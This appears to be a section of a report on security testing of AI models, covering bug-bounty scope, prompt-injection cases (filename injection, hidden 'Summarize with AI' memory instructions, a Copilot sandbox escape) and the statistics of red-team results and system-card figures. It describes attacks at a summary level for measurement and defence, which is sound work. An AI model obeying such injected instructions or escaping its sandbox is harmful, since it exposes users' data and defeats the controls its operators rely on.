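Microsoft followed its published rules on the system prompt. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, takes a similar view. TecnetOne reports that OWASP sees a risk only if the prompt contains sensitive data, enforces a security rule or helps someone get around other controls. Neither account of the dispute mentions a secret in Copilot's prompt.

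The upload filter is a harder case, because Microsoft had set a restriction and Russell had circumvented it. Whether that matters depends on the filter's purpose. If it protects users from opening a dangerous file by accident, someone who deliberately encodes the file endangers only their own session. If a company relies on it to keep employees from uploading certain files, an employee who gets around it has broken the company's rule. Under the NIST taxonomy, getting around such a restriction could count as misuse even if it harms no one else.

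Copilot can run code in its sandbox, so running commands there is not necessarily a breach. It becomes one when someone gains privileges they should not have inside the sandbox, or gets out of it. The security firm Eye Security obtained root access, which gives full control over the sandbox, but reported that this gained it "absolutely nothing", because it found no interesting files and no way out. Microsoft still fixed the flaw and rated it as moderate, but paid no award.

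That decision is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that a vulnerability must harm another user, but it makes sense as a precaution. In August, Knight (2026) reported in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs had used a Word document to get out of Copilot's sandbox and into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A flaw inside a sandbox may affect only one session until someone combines it with a second flaw. For this reason, engineers have long treated extra privileges as a problem even when they haven't yet harmed anyone.

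### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Security teams outside the vendor depend on shared records. A CVE number identifies a particular flaw, a CWE category describes the type of mistake behind it, and a CVSS score rates its severity. All three systems work for prompt injections with conventional consequences. The bounty platform Intigriti gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. If a prompt injection makes the chatbot return another customer's order, the flaw breaches confidentiality and an analyst can score it in the usual way.

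The fit is worse when the flaw depends on the model's behaviour. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a flaw in a programming assistant. The assistant added file names to the user's prompt, so an attacker could write an instruction as a file name and the assistant would follow it. Tenable verified this with version 0.28.0 and the model Claude Sonnet 4, but the attack did not work on every attempt.

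A record of affected versions is less informative for AI assistants than for other software. If the user selects another model, the attack may work more or less often even though the assistant's version number stays the same, so an administrator who knows only that number cannot tell how exposed the company is.

Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity. CVSS has a field for an attack's complexity, but none for how often the attack succeeds under identical conditions. A prompt injection that works three times in ten is not necessarily complex, since the attacker may only have to send the same text again. One analyst could therefore rate the complexity as low and another as high, giving the same attack different scores.

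CWE categories classify flaws by what the programmer did wrong. The older injection categories, which analysts used for the Copilot flaws, are a poor fit for attacks written in ordinary sentences. A newer category, CWE-1427, covers software that builds prompts from outside input so that the model cannot distinguish this input from the developer's instructions. This describes prompt injection better, but it applies to almost any assistant that reads email, so it does not help to identify the faulty ones.

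According to Intigriti, harmful content does not fit CVSS at all because it damages people, a brand or regulatory compliance. CVSS 4.0 has a safety field, but it covers predictable physical injury when someone exploits a technical flaw, so it would suit a hijacked robot arm better than a model that gives biased advice. A company that tracks only CVSS scores will therefore miss problems with harmful content, even if it considers them more serious than a leaked email address.

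### Harm to someone other than the person typing

Despite their differences, the security programmes mostly look for an effect on someone other than the person who types the prompt. A reviewer can often apply this criterion without judging whether a text is offensive or true. It also distinguishes between the stranger whose email takes Alice's bank statement and a user who tries to make a chatbot swear. The criterion resembles Lampson's original motive for protection.

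In most rules, however, "someone else" means another user or the vendor. Alice's fraudulent letter could harm her bank, which is neither. The security programmes would exclude the letter as a content problem, and the special programmes for jailbreaks would exclude it because it has nothing to do with biological threats.

Vendors also make exceptions when they are the victims. Of the ten surveyed policies that mention model extraction, nine put it in scope, because a copied model is lost intellectual property. A copied system prompt may also reveal the developer's work, yet Microsoft excludes it. Both involve information that somebody might want to keep secret, so the criterion alone cannot explain the difference. The vendors have decided that only the model parameters are worth protecting as secrets.

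Manipulated advice is another difficult case. In 2026, Microsoft found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies were using to try to influence people's AI assistants. The companies had placed "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, and each button opened an assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The stored memory may affect the assistant's later advice about health or money.

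The user is the victim and the company is the attacker, so the criterion applies. But no data leaves the account, and if the result is only biased advice, Microsoft's late 2024 table would classify it as a content-related issue. Under Google's rules, the altered memory could count as persistent manipulation of the victim's AI environment. The memory entry is a better test of whether this is a vulnerability than the advice, because an investigator can check it more easily.

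Harm to others is also not always enough for a reward. Puzzles that make a reasoning model run for a long time can slow the service for everyone, but Microsoft and Anthropic exclude denial of service from their reward programmes. Anthropic also forbids researchers from testing it, because a test could interrupt service for paying customers. Microsoft includes such slowdowns in its vulnerability classification, so its exclusion reflects how the programme works, not what the company considers a vulnerability.

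A rule can also fail without harming anyone else. Copilot summarised users' own emails for them even though the emails were labelled confidential. A bounty reviewer looking for a victim other than the user might have closed a report of this. For access control, the better test is whether the system enforced the owner's rule, because the owner may have set it to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

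The criterion also leaves out people whom a model harms without any attacker. If Alice asks how many painkillers she may take and gets a dangerous answer, she is both the user and the victim. The security programmes would not pay for a report of this, and an engineer may have no single flaw to repair. Yet many publicly reported incidents involve harms of this kind. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of publicly reported incidents involving the companies they studied, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident figures rely heavily on news coverage, and journalists may notice a chatbot's false statement more readily than a quietly repaired leak. For these problems, Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting channels, monitoring of how people use the products,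 and enough shared data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not argue that vendors should add the problems to their bug bounties.

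## What security testing can establish without formal guarantees

A bug bounty report describes an attack that worked, but companies also need to know what to conclude when testers attack a product and fail. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can establish that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. If a researcher gets Alice's assistant to forward her bank statement even once, the assistant is insecure, whereas a thousand failed attempts don't rule out that the next one will work.

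The same is true of ordinary software, as Saltzer and Schroeder recognised when they called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement. Herley also concludes that no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary. Suppose a consultant tells Alice's employer that no assistant can be secure without a filter for malicious instructions. To refute this, a critic would have to find a secure assistant that has no filter, but nobody can observe that an assistant is secure. The claim that a filter is enough is easier to refute, because a single attack that gets past the filter disproves it. Herley warns that defences therefore accumulate. A new attack can justify adding one, but no observation can justify removing one, and companies have no systematic way to decide which matter most.

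Formal proofs avoid this problem, but only for the properties they cover and under the assumptions they make. Most deployed assistants have no such proof, so their developers rely on tests.

### Why models are harder to test

A payroll program normally gives the same result for the same input, so each case needs only one test, and the payroll database was small enough to test completely. A language model's answers are random, so an attack that failed once may succeed when repeated, and there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

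The payroll tester also knows which result is correct, whereas someone testing a model has to judge each answer. A test can produce thousands of answers, so testers usually have another program judge them, and that program also makes mistakes.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, appeared on 1 September. About ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version. Derczynski and colleagues note that providers sometimes change a deployed model from one day to the next. Developers of ordinary software can compare the old code with the new to see which parts to test again, but comparing two sets of model parameters does not reveal which prompts will now get different answers.

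### No successes in 300 attempts

Statistics can still turn a series of failed attacks into a limited conclusion. Suppose testers draw attacks at random from a large collection and run each one once. If p is the probability that an attack drawn this way succeeds, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attacks would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A higher success rate would make this result even less likely, so if all 300 attacks fail, 1 percent is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate. For larger tests in which all n attacks fail, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound.

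Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated such bounds for common test sets used in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The last column below gives the chance that a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass without a single failure:

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | 95 percent upper bound | Chance of this result at a true rate of 0.1 percent |
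|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

A test in which every attack fails is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose a company considers an attack equally likely to have a success rate of 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 failed attacks, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44 percent.

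A test in which one attack succeeds can still be evidence that attacks on the model rarely work. If 1 percent of attacks succeeded, testers would expect about five successes in 520 attempts, so seeing only one makes the lower rate of 0.5 percent more likely. This is consistent with Herley's argument, because the single success proves that the attack is possible, while the comparison concerns how often it works.

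All of these figures assume independent attempts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same few ideas. Kaur recommends a standard correction for such clusters. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between results in a cluster is ρ, the effective number of prompts is approximately:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If testers made 300 attacks from 30 templates, with ten versions of each, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to 158 and raises the upper bound from 1 to about 1.9 percent. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

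### An attacker with many attempts

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that attacker's chance below 5 percent, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.05 percent. Testers would need roughly 5,800 failed attacks in a row to support that claim with 95 percent confidence. At these thresholds, they need about 58 failed attacks for every attempt the attacker can make.

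Repeated attacks on real models do not succeed at exactly the rate they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack worked 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6 percent, and 100 attempts raised it to 63 percent. With an independent 4.7 percent chance on every attempt, the rates would have been 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

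This is likely because some test cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an assistant has ten kinds of task, and attacks on one of them succeed half the time while attacks on the other nine never do. The average success rate is 5 percent. If every task had that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task would succeed at least once about 99 percent of the time. Here the chance is only about 10 percent, because the attacker has to land on the weak task. But an attacker who can choose that task needs only two attempts on average. The average rate therefore understates the risk to the weak task, which is the one an attacker would choose, and overstates it for the rest.

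The software around the model also changes how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company that planned to let the model operate its employees' computers could not rely on the result of the programming test.

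### Attackers who adapt

An upper bound on an attack success rate applies only to attacks like those in the sample. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger, who had earlier collected exploits against many AI products, then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts.

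The first result may have been correct. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound was 0.4 percent. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, only 72 runs count as independent, and the bound was 4.1 percent. Both figures are far below 60 percent, but they apply only to the kinds of attack that the scenarios included. Prompt injection tests usually check whether a model obeys a hidden instruction, and Rehberger's attack never told the model to do anything harmful.

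Kaur makes the general argument that a system may fail on inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use. Passing the test therefore puts no upper limit on how often the system will fail in practice, unless the tester can show that the test inputs are similar enough to the real ones. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Ordinary users' questions should differ from attacks, which weakens this evidence, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

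Attackers who learn from their attempts also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. If Alice's assistant refuses a request in a stranger's first email, its reply may help the stranger write a better second one, so the tenth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, although the developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

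Testers can use adaptive attackers themselves, but according to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts and revises each based on the last reply has run only one trial. A second trial would require another expert, or repeating the procedure from the beginning without using anything learned from the first. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

A single such trial can still be informative if the attacker usually breaks weak systems and rarely breaks strong ones. Suppose a team can break 90 percent of vulnerable systems but only 10 percent of those with acceptable security. If a company thinks its system is equally likely to be vulnerable or acceptable and the team fails to break it, the probability that it is acceptable rises to 90 percent. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence for distinguishing a failure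 rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent.

Suppose another team also breaks 90 percent of vulnerable systems, but breaks 85 percent of acceptable ones as well, perhaps because it counts trivial effects as successes. If this team failed to break a system, the probability that the system is acceptable would rise only to 60 percent. Both teams have the same success rate on vulnerable systems, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is acceptable. To measure that, testers have to try their methods on a system they know to be vulnerable and on one they consider acceptable. Kaur found that companies often build systems suitable for the first test but almost never publish the results.

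### How garak scores a model

Many organisations cannot hire experts for repeated testing, and automated tools let them run known attacks cheaply. Derczynski and colleagues modelled the tool garak on Nmap, a program that sends data to computers on a network and analyses their replies. In garak, a probe sends prompts to a system to test for one kind of weakness, and a detector examines the replies. A third component, called a buff, can vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

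One garak probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. This is a security problem because an attacker could register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. The detector can look up each recommended name in a public index, so its results are fairly reliable. Other detectors search for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" and miss cases where the model complies in different words. To detect toxic language, garak uses a classifier, which also makes errors.

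At the end of a run, garak produces a complete log, a separate list of the failures and a summary. Users can group the results by any of several lists of AI risks, and the choice affects the headline figures. Successful attacks can also be used to train garak's attack generator, so that later tests include prompts developers have not seen.

AVID (2026), an open database of AI vulnerabilities, published a typical result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The probe tried to make the model abandon a long prompt and follow an inserted instruction. The model passed 253 of 256 tests and received a score of 98.8 and a green mark. The observed failure rate was 1.2 percent, but if the tests were independent, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. The three failures also show that the attack can work, which the green mark tends to obscure.

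Derczynski and colleagues object to using such results as a benchmark. Developers can prepare a model for known prompts without making it resist new ones, so scores improve while the test becomes less relevant. What counts as a failure also depends on the deployment, and testers who use a fixed list of attacks assume they already know what to look for. Red teaming is meant to find what the developers overlooked, and Derczynski and colleagues consider success rates a poor measure of that.

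The argument against ranking models by a single score is convincing, but a fixed test is still useful for comparing results before and after an update. If a company runs the same probe with the same settings both times, a rise from 3 to 60 failures deserves investigation whatever the absolute numbers mean. The company still needs other tests for the surrounding system. The garak paper excludes code execution and inadequate access controls, so a good score would not show whether Alice's mail server sends her bank statement to strangers.

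### When success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another would violate the first condition, however many patients took part.

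Studies of jailbreaks sometimes make an equivalent mistake. In one comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. But the new method got 392 answers to each forbidden request, while the older one got a single answer. For the new method, a request counted as a success if a selected answer passed the final check. A request with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the figures do not show which method is better.

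Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had achieved 88 percent. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that anyone who presents a new jailbreak should first compare it with repetition.

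The second condition fails if the test requests are a poor sample of what the developer forbids. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. The team found only one request out of ten about politics whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about security.

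Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is:

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two models succeed 50 percent of the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. On the first model, it correctly flags 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second, it flags 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second model looks much weaker, although only the judge's errors differ.

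When attacks rarely succeed, the judge's errors can outnumber the real successes. If attacks succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, more than 95 percent of the recorded successes will be false. People can check the recorded successes by hand, but missed successes are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers that nobody reads. If a judge misses 30 percent of successes, 300 attempts with no recorded success support an upper bound of 1.4 percent on the success rate, instead of 1 percent.

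Tests for leaks often avoid this problem. A short program can check whether an agent sent Alice's bank statement to a certain address, and a search for a random string can establish whether a model revealed it. The judge matters more when success means a harmful or misleading answer.

### Figures in recent system cards

Companies now publish success rates for prompt injection when they release a model. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that have more authority, while in an indirect attack, the instruction is in material that the model receives through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the corresponding results for a newer model from October. The Decoder reports results from Anthropic's July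 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | direct attacks | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
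| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Each company seems to have made progress. Opus 5 failed less than half as often as Opus 4.8 on the same kind of test. Indirect attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded about a quarter less often than before, which is an improvement if the company used equally strong attacks both times.

Comparing the companies is much less useful. An attacker had up to 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test, whereas OpenAI's figures are shares of individual attempts. If the attacks had been the same, Opus 5's advantage would be much larger than the gap between Anthropic's 2.0 percent and OpenAI's 2.87 percent. But the attacks were different, so the advantage could also be smaller or disappear.

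None of these figures is the probability that a customer will suffer a breach. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's tests, and it applies to the others too. That probability also depends on how many people attack, what the agent may access and which safeguards the customer adds. If every attempt against GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, 24 attempts would give about a 50 percent chance of at least one success. But an agent without permission to send anything could not leak a bank statement even if all 24 attempts succeeded.

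The finding of zero successful attacks on browser agents also needs an upper bound. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 2.3 percent. More attempts per scenario would give better evidence about those scenarios, but not about attacks they don't include.

The choice of test may matter most for the strongest models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security firm PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that its tests are harder than others. But if that description is correct, a customer who had seen only the other benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that nobody could successfully attack the model.

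OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer would need to know how many attacks were tried, and what kinds, to judge how far to rely on that description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more careful in its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In an update, OpenAI acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". By Herley's argument, the same caution applies to security tests.

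### Public attack competitions

A company's own testers may share its blind spots, so some organisations invite the public to attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition with 22 agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (about 3 percent) caused an agent to violate a policy, for instance by giving out data without authorisation. But when the researchers built a benchmark from the best attacks, nearly all the agents they tested violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

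Competitions are good at finding attacks that a small team would miss, because participants have different ideas and a reason to keep trying. The average success rate is harder to interpret because it includes beginners' first attempts and may include hundreds of copies of an attack that has already worked. A competition with more beginners would have a lower average rate even if the agents were no safer. The number of attempts a skilled attacker needs is a better measure.

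Prizes also affect what people look for. If the rules reward a forbidden bank transfer, participants have little reason to report a slow leak of private facts through ordinary answers. A competition that nobody wins therefore has the same limitation as other tests that find nothing, although the result is more impressive if thousands of people had a strong incentive to win.

### Forecasting rare failures

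A popular model may receive billions of requests, so even a failure that occurs once in ten million answers will happen. Ordinary tests are too small to find it reliably. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such risks from much smaller samples.

For each prompt, the method estimates the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, which can be slightly above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. It then measures how the highest probability in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of one in 1,000.

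Jones and colleagues found that this growth was regular enough for them to make useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They applied the method to behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. Before release, a company could use such a forecast to judge whether a failure that no tester has seen is likely to appear in the first month.

The forecast depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. This may be a reasonable assumption for millions of ordinary users over a short period, but it is a poor one for attackers, who deliberately search for the worst prompt. The forecast can also fail if very rare prompts affect the model differently from the test prompts.

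### Whether red teaming is for show

Critics can make a strong case that red teaming mainly reassures customers and regulators. A company usually chooses the tests, the attackers and the figures it publishes. If an old test finds nothing, the company can report a success without learning anything. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the tests could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

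Reports also omit facts that readers need. Kaur examined nine documents from leading AI companies and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harmful behaviour. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that an early model, Claude 2, gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

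*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) reports little agreement among companies about what red teaming should cover or what should happen after it. Red teaming cannot justify a general claim that a model is safe.

Security tests can improve decisions without proving security. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, to find weaknesses before release and train later models to resist them. Repairing one weakness helps even if others remain. Test results can also guide customers. For example, after reading the results for Opus 4.6, a company could let the model write programs in a restricted environment but not operate computers that hold private data.

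The two sides are often talking about different uses of the same test. A test is for show if a bad result would not have changed anything. Kaur therefore recommends that companies publish their criteria before they run a test, including which result would delay a release. Companies also have to decide how much evidence they need. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the company thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be at an acceptable level or at twice that level. If the higher rate is 1 percent, 915 tests without a failure would justify the release. If it is 0.01 percent, the company would need more than 92,000, and should probably look for another kind of evidence, such as strict limits on what the agent can do.

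### Claims that a test can support

The strongest claim that security testing can support is that a particular breach is possible. This claim requires a record of the version, the settings and the prompts so that other people can repeat the attack, though they may have to try more than once. An attack that works three times in ten has a 17 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so a vendor who tries it five times without success has not refuted the report.

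A test can also show whether an update made a known problem better or worse. An attack that works in 60 percent of attempts would fail 20 times in a row only about once in 90 million cases, so 20 straight failures after a repair are strong evidence that the attack now works less often. Small changes in rare failures are much harder to detect. Testers need about 3,700 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a drop from 1 to 0.5 percent. They should also try new versions of the attack, because the developer may have blocked only the original wording.

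Testers can measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. OpenAI did so when it paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini with and without its new training. This comparison helps with the problem Herley describes. Nobody can show that a filter is necessary for security, but testers can switch it off and measure how much easier a given set of attacks becomes. If the difference is small, the company has a reason to spend money on another defence, although the filter might still stop attacks that the testers did not try.

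Finally, a test can put an upper bound on a failure rate under a stated threat model. Careful testers of Alice's assistant might report that strangers who could only send email and could not see the replies never obtained a bank statement in 300 independent attempts, so with 95 percent confidence such attacks succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The testers should also name the model version, the tools it could use and the collection from which they drew the emails. The bound would not apply to a stranger who reads the assistant's replies and tries again, or to the assistant after its next update.
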